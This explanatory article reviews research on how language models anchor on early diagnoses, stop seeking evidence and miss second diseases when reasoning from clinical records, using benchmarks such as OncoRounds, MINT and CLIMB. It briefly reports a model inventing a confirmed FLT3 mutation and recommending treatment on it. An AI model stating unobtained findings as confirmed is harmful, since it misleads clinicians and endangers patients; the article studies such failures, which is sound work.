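# Self-reinforcing errors when a single language model diagnoses from clinical records

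## What a self-reinforcing diagnostic error is

A large language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that writes by predicting what comes next. Health systems are bringing these models into clinical work, and the proposed uses include triage, diagnosis and second opinions, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026). In the simplest arrangement, which researchers call a single-agent system, one model reads the patient's record, forms a diagnosis and reports it without a separate reviewer. One concern about this arrangement is self-reinforcing error, a mistake that makes later steps more likely to repeat or strengthen it. The model may settle on a wrong diagnosis early, interpret the remaining evidence to fit, and become more confident without having learned anything that justifies it.

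Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They tested 32 models on OncoRounds, a set of 20 blood-cancer cases in which the model has to request information one item at a time. In case 7, a 70-year-old man has a new nodule on his left ankle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 initially listed seven possible diagnoses, with Kaposi sarcoma (a cancer that forms dark or purplish lumps on the skin and is more common in people with HIV) first and lymphoma (a cancer of the white blood cells) sixth. It then received the man's medication list, which included the antibiotic co-trimoxazole and the antiviral valaciclovir. People with HIV often take these drugs to prevent infections. The model assumed that the man had HIV, attributed his low blood counts and low sodium to it, and stayed with Kaposi sarcoma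 for the whole first round.

The man did not have HIV. Doctors also prescribe these two drugs after chemotherapy or a stem-cell transplant, when the immune system is weak, which is why he was taking them. His lymphoma had come back.

The patient is fictional. A haematologist wrote the cases from scratch so that they would be unlikely to appear in models' training data. The model's output is real, but another model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the error, and the researchers then reviewed the published excerpts. The case is useful because Kaposi sarcoma was at the top of the model's list before it saw the drugs, so it cannot have inferred the diagnosis from them. The drugs had at least two possible explanations, and the model chose the one that fit the diagnosis it already had.

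### Why an early guess becomes input

A clinical record combines different kinds of documents. *RE-MCDF* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into five parts: the chief complaint (why the patient came), the history of the present illness, the past medical history, the physical examination, and the auxiliary examinations, such as laboratory tests and scans. Some parts are long and others nearly empty, and much of the content is irrelevant to the problem at hand. A record also usually has more than one correct diagnosis. In 1,024 neurology records that Shen and colleagues collected from a single hospital, patients had more than five confirmed diagnoses on average.

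In case 7, the first round lacks the most useful part of the record, the detailed treatment history. OncoRounds withholds it until the third and last round, so a model in the first round has to infer the patient's history from his medications. This setup is artificial, but doctors also see incomplete histories.

A language model handles all this material as text. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given its context, which is all the text in front of it, including what it has already written. It picks one token, adds it to the context, and repeats the process. A laboratory blood count and the model's own guess from two paragraphs earlier are both part of the context, so both affect what it writes next. In OncoRounds, the accumulated requests, results, earlier diagnoses and reasoning can exceed 10,000 tokens by the final round.

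The effect is easier to see in arithmetic than in medicine. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes asking GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered that it was not and justified this with the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677. On the study's yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, before doing any working. Once that word is in the context, the text that follows has to support it to stay coherent.

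These 2023 models answered without reasoning first, and the problem has only partly gone away in newer models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave newer models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of five-letter words, then named words turn by turn and asked for a running total. The models were given all the knowledge they needed and had no planning to do. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a set share of errors. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Each turn's score depended only on whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so an old wrong total carried forward cannot explain the decline. Accuracy also declined in very large models. Sinha and colleagues attribute the decline to training, because a model that has learned to produce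 the most likely continuation will assign a higher probability to another error after a run of errors.

Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were an exception. They kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, and they did not refer back to those answers in their written reasoning. A model working through a patient's record could in principle do something similar by returning to the findings instead of its last diagnosis, but whether it does would have to be tested.

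Reasoning may not always protect against these errors. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in a conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own previous reply, and left them uncorrected. Performance fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding across three strong models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro (run with a limited allowance for reasoning) and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model from the Kaposi case. Across their experiments, repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by a further 14% or more. These results show that the mechanism exists, but none of the tasks was medical, so they don't show how much it matters in diagnosis.

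### Terms borrowed from research on doctors

Doctors had names for errors of this kind long before language models existed. Most of these errors are ways of mishandling a differential diagnosis, which is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, ranked by likelihood. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first hypothesis or the first findings. Premature closure is settling on a diagnosis before considering enough evidence. Confirmation bias is seeking or interpreting evidence in a way that favours the hypothesis already held. Search satisficing, which is closely related to premature closure, is finding one plausible explanation and then no longer looking for others.

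Much of this vocabulary reached studies of language models through Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician who wrote about cognitive errors in diagnosis in 2003 and published a general model of diagnostic reasoning in 2009. In that model, a fast process recognises patterns and a slow one deliberately tests hypotheses. Errors arise when a doctor fails to notice that a quick impression needs slower, deliberate testing. Braitsch and colleagues adapted their error labels from the 2009 paper.

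Their appendix has a clear instance of confirmation bias. In a case of acute myeloid leukaemia, a smaller model, Qwen3 Next 80B, had the right diagnosis in the first round. In the second, it switched to a rarer subtype because of one weakly positive cell marker and disregarded two other markers that were strong evidence against that subtype. The switch would have changed the treatment. The case also shows that this kind of error can start with a hypothesis adopted after a correct first diagnosis.

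*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines premature closure in a model as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty". This includes any answer given when it would have been safer to ask for clarification, abstain, refuse or escalate. The definition is broader than the clinical one because it covers a single reply to a single question, where there is no sequence of evidence to cut short.

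The labels are also less precise than they appear. Three models in OncoRounds fixed on Kaposi sarcoma in case 7, and the evaluating model labeled the mistake differently each time: anchoring for Claude Sonnet 4.6, premature closure for Claude Opus 4.6, and availability bias (overweighting diagnoses that come easily to mind) for Kimi K2 Thinking. The three may have gone wrong in different ways, but it seems at least as likely that the categories overlap and that the choice between them is partly arbitrary.

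Amoei and colleagues point out that a doctor and a model can both "anchor" through different mechanisms and on different patients. Doctors' errors are associated with fatigue and burnout, while a model's anchoring plausibly depends on what the prompt contains and in what order. But models learn from text that people wrote, and may have picked up the same habits along with the medical knowledge. The word "anchoring" therefore describes a pattern in the output and leaves the cause open. Whether the doctor and the model anchor on the same cases matters for any plan to have one check the other, because a doctor who does so will not catch the model's mistakes.

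### The claim, and its three parts

Shen and colleagues write that single-agent systems are vulnerable to self-reinforcing errors because their predictions "lack independent validation and can drift toward spurious conclusions". Drift here means a change in diagnosis or confidence that no new evidence justifies. Independent validation means a check whose mistakes do not depend on the mistakes of the reasoning it checks. Independence comes in degrees. A different model is a more independent check than a second run of the same model, and a laboratory test that neither model has influenced is more independent than either.

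The sentence is a motive for the paper, not one of its findings. Shen and colleagues built a system that surrounds the diagnosing model with reviewing roles and a medical database, and measured the accuracy of its final diagnoses. They also removed components one at a time to see what each contributed, and asked neurologists to judge samples of the reasoning. None of these experiments follows a diagnosis, or the confidence attached to it, from one step to the next. One would expect a better final score whether the system was interrupting a self-reinforcing error or the database was simply supplying facts that the model lacked.

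To test the claim it helps to take it apart. It combines three statements:

1. A wrong first diagnosis tends to persist as the model goes on working.
2. The model's confidence in its diagnosis rises without new evidence.
3. Outside checks repair such errors better than the model's own review does.

Any of these could be true without the others. A model might keep a wrong diagnosis but still express appropriate uncertainty about it, and a reader who saw that uncertainty would know to check again. It might also become more confident in a diagnosis that happens to be right, which does the patient no immediate harm but makes the model's stated confidence an unreliable guide.

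Persistence is the easiest of the three to observe and the easiest to misinterpret. In OncoRounds, about two-thirds of the diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round were still wrong or incomplete in the last. But the last round also required a more exact answer, and hard cases remain difficult in later rounds. The informative comparison is between the same model's answers with and without its early diagnosis in the context. To test for rising confidence, researchers need to hold the record fixed and ask the model repeatedly how sure it is, because new results could justify some increase.

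Independence matters for repair because, as Amoei and colleagues put it, a second reasoner reduces error only insofar as it fails differently from the first. In Case 7, if a hospital had asked Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2 Thinking to review Claude Sonnet 4.6's diagnosis, it might well have received the same wrong answer, Kaposi sarcoma. A reviewer that overturns wrong diagnoses will also sometimes overturn right ones, so a fair test must count both.

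### Telling it apart from a gap in knowledge

A model may give the same wrong diagnosis twice because its first answer biased the second, or because it lacks the relevant medical knowledge. A model that has never learned what co-trimoxazole is for, for example, will misinterpret it every time, whatever it wrote before. The two errors look identical from the outside but need different remedies. Adding medical knowledge addresses the second but does little for a model that already has the knowledge and fails to use it.

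Zhang and colleagues found a simple way to separate false claims that a model makes to support an earlier answer from those that result from missing information. After a model had given a wrong answer and a false justification, they opened a new session without the earlier conversation and asked about the justification alone, for example whether 9677 is divisible by 13. GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims as false, and ChatGPT 67%. In those cases, the model could identify the claim as false but had still made it in support of its earlier answer. The remaining claims are consistent with missing information, and the researchers did not count them as snowballing.

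In medicine the evidence is less direct. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) put models through simulated oral examinations and sorted their diagnostic failures by type. Poor initial hypotheses accounted for 348, premature closure for 291, inadequate investigations for 90 and errors in diagnostic coding for 9. The paper attributes most of the failures to reasoning rather than missing knowledge. That conclusion may be hasty, because a language model did the sorting and missing knowledge would also produce poor initial hypotheses, the largest category.

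For the Kaposi case, the models' written output gives better evidence of their knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that this combination of drugs is typical of transplant patients, people having chemotherapy for blood cancers and people with HIV. It also noted that the nodule was dark brown, whereas Kaposi sarcoma is usually purplish, but it still chose Kaposi sarcoma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left no such note, but in another OncoRounds case it correctly inferred a past transplant from a patient's medication list. That inference was easier because the list included ruxolitinib, which points more plainly to transplant complications. Still, the model could evidently link preventive drugs of this sort to a past transplant.

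A misleading case could explain the error better than ignorance does. A dark nodule on an old man's ankle does suggest Kaposi sarcoma, and only six of the 32 models got the first-round diagnosis fully right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 might have arrived at HIV and Kaposi sarcoma even if it had never written its opening list. Testing this would require giving the model the nodule, the drugs and the blood counts all at once, many times over, both with and without the opening list in the context. OncoRounds does not include that comparison. If the model inferred HIV equally often both ways, the early guess would have done no harm, and the fault would lie in how the model interprets a medication list.

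## Answering before the evidence is in

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to testing models with and without an early diagnosis in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*. For their set of cases, called MINT, they took 1,035 diagnostic questions, mostly from exams, from five existing collections. They cut each case description into short pieces, such as the patient's age and sex, the chief complaint, or the blood results. They then showed the pieces to 11 models one at a time, over about nine turns on average.

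To check whether cutting up the text had damaged it, the researchers joined the pieces back together and gave them to the models in a single prompt. Accuracy was on average less than one percentage point lower than with the original text, so the cutting can't explain a much larger loss in the turn-by-turn version.

### Moving the question

Fang and colleagues ran each case in two ways. In the question-first version, the model sees the diagnostic question and answer options before any information about the patient, and is instructed to wait while the information is insufficient. After each new piece of information, it can wait, answer, or change an earlier answer, and it receives the remaining pieces whatever it does. In the question-last version, the model sees the same pieces in the same order but gets the question and options only at the end, so its context contains no earlier answer of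 its own.

This allows two comparisons. Within the question-first version, the gap between a model's first and final answers shows how much it corrects its early answer. The gap between that final answer and the question-last answer shows whether answering early had a lasting effect. The second comparison is imperfect because a model that sees the question first also reads all the evidence with the options already in view, but it is much closer to the comparison that the Kaposi sarcoma case lacked.

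### How early the first answers come

Med42-70B, a model further trained on medical text, answered 99.9% of cases when it had seen only the question and the options, with no facts about the case. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

Models that answered later generally lost less accuracy. In the cases with nine turns, Med42-70B's first answers were right 40.7% of the time, compared with 90.7% when it had the whole case at once. GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7 on average and lost 15.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered at turn 6.5 on average and lost 6.4 points. These models differ in many other ways, so answering later may not fully explain the smaller losses.

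Fang and colleagues also report that 55.3% of first answers came within the first two turns. In the abstract they present this as a pattern across models, but in the body of the paper the percentage accompanies a plot for GPT-5-mini alone, on cases re-split into 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns. Two turns are half of a four-turn case, so the percentage is weaker evidence of haste than it looks.

The answer options may be part of the problem. Handler and colleagues removed the correct option from 250 exam questions and told five models that they could abstain if nothing fitted. The models still picked a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. Listing options seems to prompt models to choose one, and a doctor reading a record has no such list.

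Models also answer early when questions are open-ended rather than multiple choice. Handler and colleagues tested them on open-ended health questions that physicians had judged to need more context. The models gave specific guidance anyway in 73% to 96% of cases when nothing in the question suggested danger, but in only 5% to 36% when the question suggested an emergency.

### What happens to the early answers

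The stronger models in MINT mostly did not stay with their early mistakes as they received the rest of the case, which counts against the idea that wrong first diagnoses tend to persist. The table gives Fang and colleagues' results, in percentages, for the 600 cases they drew from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams.

| Model | Whole case at once | First answer | Final answer | Question last | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Never answered (question first) |
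|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 20.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 30.9 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Med42-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 34.2 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3 | 36.2 | 29.8 | 50.2 | 9.6 | 16.0 | 27.2 |

GPT-5-mini's first answer was wrong in 23.5% of cases. It later corrected about 85% of these mistakes (20.0% of all cases) and abandoned a correct answer in only 1.7% of cases. After it had seen the whole case, its accuracy was 94.8%, almost the same as when the question came last. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI, did slightly better when it had answered early.

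This is strong evidence against the first part of the claim, at least for capable models on cases of this kind.

It doesn't hold for every model. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest in the study, gave up right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones (16.0% against 9.6%), so its final answers were less accurate than its first. When the question was held back until the end, it was right 50.2% of the time instead of 29.8%. Med42-70B fits the claim in another way. It guessed before it had the evidence and corrected a little over half of its wrong guesses, but still scored almost 11 points lower than when the question came last. It has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far more than GPT-OSS-20B, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model recovers.

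The accuracy figures in the table leave out cases without an answer. When the question came first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never answered 21.7% of cases, so its final answer was right in about 73% of all cases, compared with roughly 90% when the question came last.

MINT also makes recovery easier than it would be on a ward. The model receives all the remaining evidence, whatever it has answered. Exam questions are written so that the full description points to one option, so later evidence usually contradicts a wrong early answer. The model also only has to choose from a list, and it may have seen some of the questions in training because they are public.

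The way a case is written can also reveal the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared several descriptions of the same 1,053 hospital cases. Models identified the right group of diagnoses 19.8 percentage points more often from the history doctors wrote at discharge than from a reconstruction of what was known when the patient arrived. Deleting the names of diagnoses did not eliminate the difference. People who write exam cases also know the answer, and probably choose the details to fit it.

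### The order of the evidence

If a model answers as soon as it is given persuasive evidence, its diagnosis could depend on which facts come first. Fang and colleagues tested this by taking the MedQA cases that contained laboratory results, splitting each case over ten turns, and moving the results to turn 2, 5 or 10.

When the laboratory results came at turn 2, GPT-5-mini immediately gave its first answer 75.0% of the time, compared with 13.9% when they came at turn 5 and 8.3% when they came last. These percentages come from a plot and are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases (75.0% is 27 out of 36), although 249 cases contained laboratory results.

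Answering sooner did not make GPT-5-mini noticeably less accurate. Across the full set of reordered cases, its first answers were right 76.8% of the time when laboratory results came early, 77.6% when they came in the middle and 77.1% when they came late. That makes sense if laboratory results are informative, because a model that answers after seeing them already has useful evidence. According to the abstract, early laboratory results cause an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%, but in the paper's tables that number matches a different comparison. With laboratory results at the very end, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 69.1% of its first answers right when the question came first and 92.4% when it came last.

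Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) test the effect of evidence order better in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*. They turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 observations each, with ten candidate diagnoses. Three models independently marked the observation at which the evidence first ruled out all but the correct diagnosis, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. They then shuffled the observations before that point and left the rest in place. Unlike in MINT, an answer was final and ended the case.

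Across nine models, shuffling changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of outcomes, counting both a different diagnosis and a switch between answering and not answering. Much of this is because a model that stops at its first answer may have seen different facts depending on the order.

When a model reached the marked point under both orders, it had seen the same facts each time, but the outcomes still differed in 3.6% to 20.6% of cases, depending on the model. Feng and colleagues also measured the probabilities that the model assigned to the ten diagnoses at that point and found them nearly the same under both orders. So the order had more effect on whether and when the model committed to a diagnosis than on which diagnosis it rated most likely.

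Some of the order effect may not be anchoring, because models seem to be sensitive to small changes in their input generally. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues inserted either a repeated fact or irrelevant text into a case. Neither added any information, yet the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

Having the models reason before each decision made them answer early much more often. Seven of the nine models could run with reasoning on or off. With it on, they answered before the marked point in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases. For Qwen3-32B, early answers rose from 35.3% to 99.6% of cases, and accuracy fell from 59.2% to 13.9%, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. This is surprising because reasoning helped Qwen3 models in the running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues. But ignoring an old mistake is a different skill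 from recognising that the evidence is still insufficient, and a model could be good at only one of them. All seven models were from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, so the result may not carry over to others.

### When the patient has two diseases

A correct early diagnosis can still do harm if it leads the model to miss a second one. This matters because real records often contain several diagnoses. Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *CLIMB* by having models ask a simulated patient, played by another language model, up to 20 questions. The patient could have several conditions at once, and the interviewing model had to name them all.

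The opening complaint usually belongs to the more serious condition, so a model that finds that condition more often might be responding to its severity. To rule this out, Kesmen and colleagues constructed 195 patients who each had two equally severe conditions, and GPT-5.6 interviewed every patient twice. One interview opened with three findings from the first condition and the other with three from the second, with everything else about the patient kept the same.

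GPT-5.6 found the condition that opened the interview 65% of the time and the other condition 32% of the time. It named both in only 17% of interviews, and in 47% it named only the opening condition. Each condition took each position once, so the difference can't be due to some diseases being easier to recognise. The model missed conditions even though its instructions said that the patient might have more than one disease and that it should not stop after finding one. Gemma-4, a smaller model from Google, showed a weaker version of the same pattern, finding the opening condition 58% of the time and the other 41%. GPT-5.6 ran with its reasoning switched off, so these results don't show how it would do with reasoning on.

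The opening also seems to matter in shorter encounters. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models anchor on the chief complaint in emergency triage.

Kesmen and colleagues propose an explanation for why the second condition gets missed. Suppose a model treats diagnoses as competing alternatives, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. If it gives influenza 95%, all other diagnoses must share the remaining 5%. Findings that raise bronchitis to 40% must then lower influenza to 60% or less, even if they are no evidence against influenza and the patient has both. In general, if the leading diagnosis has probability 1 − ε and another rises to s, the leader loses at least s − ε. A model that judged each diagnosis separately would avoid this problem, because it could give influenza and bronchitis 90% each.

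Treating diagnoses as rivals also removes the reason to keep looking. Kesmen and colleagues prove a limit on how much any single finding can be expected to tell such a model. With L candidate diagnoses, and ε no greater than one half, the limit in bits is

h(ε) + ε log₂(L − 1), where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The term h(ε) is the uncertainty about whether the leading diagnosis is right, and the other term is the uncertainty about which diagnosis would replace it. With 49 candidates and the leader at 95%, the limit is about 0.57 bits, whereas the total uncertainty would be about 5.6 bits if all 49 were equally likely. Once the leading diagnosis has a very high probability, the model rates every further question as nearly worthless, including the questions that would reveal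 the second disease.

This describes an idealised reasoner, and GPT-5.6 may not work this way. The account predicts that a second disease will make the first harder to find, even with all the evidence available. Kesmen and colleagues tested this on respiratory diseases. With the full record, GPT-5.6 found a given disease in 85.7% of patients who had it alone and 77.4% of those who also had a second disease, a loss of 8.3 points. A simple statistical classifier using the same records lost only 3.6 points. GPT-5.6's larger loss fits the prediction, but the difference between the two losses was within the margin of error. The difference was larger and statistically clear when both used a shorter list of findings selected by a decision tree.

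The result of another experiment fits both explanations. When the researchers opened interviews with symptoms that both conditions cause, instead of symptoms of the first condition alone, GPT-5.6 named the second condition 51% of the time, up from 37%. A model that treats diagnoses as rivals would do this, because shared symptoms don't favour the first condition over the second. So would a model that judges each diagnosis separately and needs to see a finding that points to it.

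### Putting off the diagnosis

The obvious remedy is to withhold the question until the model has seen all the evidence. In MINT, answers given when the question came last were on average about 20 percentage points more accurate than first answers given when it came at the start. Med42-70B had the largest gain, 62.6 points on a set of dermatology cases, which is unsurprising because its first answers were blind guesses.

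How much a later question helps depends on what happens after the first answer. If the model can revise and only its final answer is used, GPT-5-mini gains almost nothing. If a doctor acts on the first answer, or the system stops there, the gain could be large. Feng and colleagues measured this by blocking every answer before the point marked as having sufficient evidence, then letting the model decide when to answer. Among the cases in which a model had originally answered too soon, accuracy rose by between 29.6 and 48.4 percentage points. Far more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The block required knowing in advance when the evidence would be sufficient, which nobody treating a patient knows.

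Asking a model to be careful is easier but less effective. When Handler and colleagues added an instruction to abstain when uncertain, it lowered the average rate of wrongly picking an answer on the exam questions with no correct option from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved the most, from 75% to 29%, but it also became less accurate on questions that did have a correct answer.

A model that waits for more evidence may also never answer. When Fang and colleagues showed the question first and told models to wait until they had enough information, MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, left 50.3% of the MedQA cases unanswered. In Feng and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 rarely answered too soon, but it left 59.8% of cases unanswered and diagnosed only 34.2% correctly. Holding the question back mostly prevents this, because its arrival signals that it is time to answer. With the question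 held back, MedGemma-27B left only 0.3% of cases unanswered.

Fang and colleagues, however, describe the question-last version as a tool for analysis and not as a realistic way to run a system. In a hospital, someone would have to decide when to ask the question, since records have no fixed end and some patients need treatment before all their results are back.

Waiting also helps only if the missing evidence arrives, as it always does in MINT. But when Kesmen and colleagues made GPT-5.6 keep asking questions after it was ready to stop, up to the limit of 20, it mostly added wrong diagnoses to its list. After 20 questions, it had found an average of 1.3 conditions in patients with two and 1.9 in patients with four. A model that has to request its own evidence, as in OncoRounds, also can't put off thinking about the diagnosis, because it needs some idea of what might be wrong to know what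 to ask for.

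## How a first diagnosis shapes the search for evidence

A model that has to request its evidence lacks the protection that MINT's models had. It chooses questions based on its working diagnosis, then uses the replies to make its next diagnosis. If an early diagnosis is wrong, the model may never request the facts that would contradict it.

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two dialogues that begin the same way. A patient tells the examining model about a headache that has lasted three weeks. The cause is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if untreated. In the first dialogue, the model asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain when chewing and changes in vision. The patient has these symptoms, and the model makes the right diagnosis. In the second, the model suspects migraine or tension headache from the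 start, asks only about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and wrongly diagnoses a tension headache.

The questions in the second dialogue are reasonable for a headache, but patients with either disease would answer them in much the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people with tension headaches and 50% of people with giant cell arteritis report stress. A "yes" then multiplies the odds in favour of tension headache by only 1.2. Suppose also that 40% of people with arteritis and 2% of people with tension headaches have jaw pain when chewing. A "yes" to a question about jaw pain then multiplies the odds in favour of arteritis by 20. A model could interpret every reply correctly and still get the diagnosis wrong because it never asked about jaw pain.

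Nothing in the second transcript contradicts a tension headache, so a reviewer who reads only the transcript has to notice what is missing from it. Chouayfati and colleagues propose detecting such gaps automatically by matching each question to the diseases whose symptoms it covers. In the second dialogue, no question would match giant cell arteritis. The dialogues illustrate the failure in condensed form, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it happens.

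### Stopping at a plausible explanation

A model can also stop requesting tests too soon, and OncoRounds contains examples. In case 8, a 78-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with a fever, a cough and worsening fatigue. Although it had been told that the cases were about blood diseases, Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any tests, including the blood count that would have shown leukaemia cells.

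In case 11, a 32-year-old woman has a lymphoma in her neck and chest. In its reasoning trace (the steps a model writes before its answer), GPT-OSS-20B noted that it needed a genetic test for rearrangements of the MYC and BCL2 genes. Patients with both rearrangements need more intensive chemotherapy. The model did not request the test, which would have shown both. It wrote that, without a result, it could assume the ordinary form of the disease, and it chose the standard treatment.

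The model treated a missing result as negative, even though it had named the test and identified why it mattered. A simple gap in knowledge therefore doesn't explain the error.

### What OncoRounds measured

Braitsch and colleagues designed OncoRounds to measure how well models seek information. Its three rounds cover a first visit, the first week in hospital and the planning of long-term treatment. Blood counts and simple imaging are available in the first round, biopsies in the second, and full genetic results in the third. In each round, the model requests information and then commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

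GPT-5 Mini matches each request to the items in the case file. Five copies of the same model then compare the diagnosis with a haematologist's reference and grade it correct, partially correct or incorrect by majority vote. The table gives averages across all 32 models.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per case | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
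| Diagnosis correct | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Diagnosis partially correct | 34.3% | 48.7% | 46.8% |
| Diagnosis incorrect | 17.0% | 6.7% | 11.6% |

The share of data that models obtained fell by more than half in the last round, when the genetic results that guide treatment became available. Models that obtained more of the data tended to score higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 68.1% accurate overall.

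The researchers compared the first and third rounds in 630 pairings of a model with a case. The first diagnosis was incorrect or only partially correct in 323 pairings, and in 212 of those (65.6%) the last diagnosis was too. The other 307 pairings began with a correct diagnosis, but 156 of them (50.8%) ended with one that was not fully correct.

Models differed widely in how often they recovered from a faulty first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 recovered in all six of its cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in seven of eight, whereas Qwen3 Next 80B recovered in one of 14 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none of nine. Claude Opus 4.5 also made more requests in the first round, 12 per case against 6.5 for Qwen3 Next 80B. Because the numbers are small, a single case can change a model's recovery rate considerably.

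### How much of this is persistence?

Braitsch and colleagues write that incorrect diagnoses persisted at "nearly twice the rate" of correct ones, but their own figures are 65.6% and 49.2%, a ratio of about 1.3. "Nearly twice" would describe the ratio of the 212 incorrect diagnoses that persisted to the 111 that the models corrected.

Of the pairings that began right, 49.2% finished with a fully correct answer, compared with 34.4% of the others. These rates would be equal if the first diagnosis had no connection with the last. The gap of about 15 percentage points is real but modest, and it needn't come from self-reinforcement, because hard cases and weak models would produce one too.

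Much of the apparent persistence arises because the last round was hard for every model. In case 3, the correct first-round answer is myelodysplastic syndrome, a disease in which the bone marrow makes defective blood cells. By the third round the patient has acute myeloid leukaemia, and full credit requires the subtype, the chromosome abnormalities, the risk category and that the disease has come back or resisted treatment. Of the 29 models that began with a correct diagnosis, 26 lost full credit. Among them was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose answer included the leukaemia and its complex chromosome abnormalities but used a different label for the subtype and left out the risk category.

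In case 20, by contrast, the reference diagnosis hardly changes between rounds, and all 30 models that were right at first were still right at the end. Three of the 20 cases account for 70 of the 156 deteriorations.

Braitsch and colleagues recognise this. They conclude that the models generally anchored on their initial level of detail and failed to refine it, rather than anchoring on the wrong disease. That can still harm a patient, because treatment depends on the subtype. But this failure differs from the one in the Kaposi sarcoma case, and it gives less support to the idea that a model's wrong diagnosis becomes harder to correct once made.

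The reasoning traces are also inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.6 examined 1,008 traces from 17 models and labelled an error such as anchoring or premature closure in only 89 of them (8.8%), although well over half of all diagnoses in the study were not fully correct. Biased reasoning may be uncommon, or the traces may fail to show it, because a test the model never considered would not appear in them. The labelling scheme also excluded incomplete workups and missed findings, which the researchers measured separately.

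The reasoning in 91% of the traces met the threshold for high quality on a scoring scheme developed for doctors' admission notes. But a careful argument may use only a quarter of the available data, so a reviewer who judges a diagnosis by the quality of the model's argument could easily approve a wrong one.

The models could also see how the graders had marked their earlier rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, noted in one trace that nearly all of its second-round treatment plan had been wrong. Some recoveries may therefore be partly due to feedback that no hospital would provide. The feedback could also mislead the models. In case 6, the patient had a rare blood cancer, but Qwen3 Next 80B diagnosed an overgrowth of white blood cells that can follow a transplant. The graders marked this as partially correct, and in the next round the model listed the diagnosis as correct and kept it.

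### Why the models asked for so little

An early diagnosis may have made models less likely to request further tests, but the instructions are a simpler explanation for part of the fall to 26%. The last round's prompt told the model to provide a definitive diagnosis and treatment plan, and some models took this to mean they should make no more requests. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote that the chromosome results were critical, then decided the wording meant it should answer immediately.

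Gemini 3.1 Pro drew the same conclusion in case 14, where a young woman's leukaemia has returned after a transplant. It answered without requesting the genetic results, described a mutation in the FLT3 gene as confirmed, and recommended a drug that targets it. The results would have shown a mutation in a different gene, TP53. A misreading of the instructions may have started the error, but the model then invented a finding and based its treatment recommendation on it.

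About 41% of requests did not produce the information directly, because they were invalid, came too early, or needed redirecting to a similar item. After several refusals, a model might reasonably predict that the next request will fail too.

The correlation between data obtained and accuracy may also exist because stronger models both ask for more data and reason better. The number of requests alone doesn't determine the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made slightly fewer requests than average and came fourth of the 32 models, while GLM 4.7 made more than average and came 25th.

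An older experiment gives better evidence that the amount of information matters in itself. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) had models question a simulated patient and order tests, and varied the number of exchanges allowed. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of patients correctly with 20 exchanges and 25% with ten. The model was the same each time, so differences in ability can't explain the drop. It was slightly less accurate with 30 exchanges than with 20, so more questions don't always help. Being cut off also differs from choosing to stop, because a model that chooses to stop may already have asked its most useful questions.

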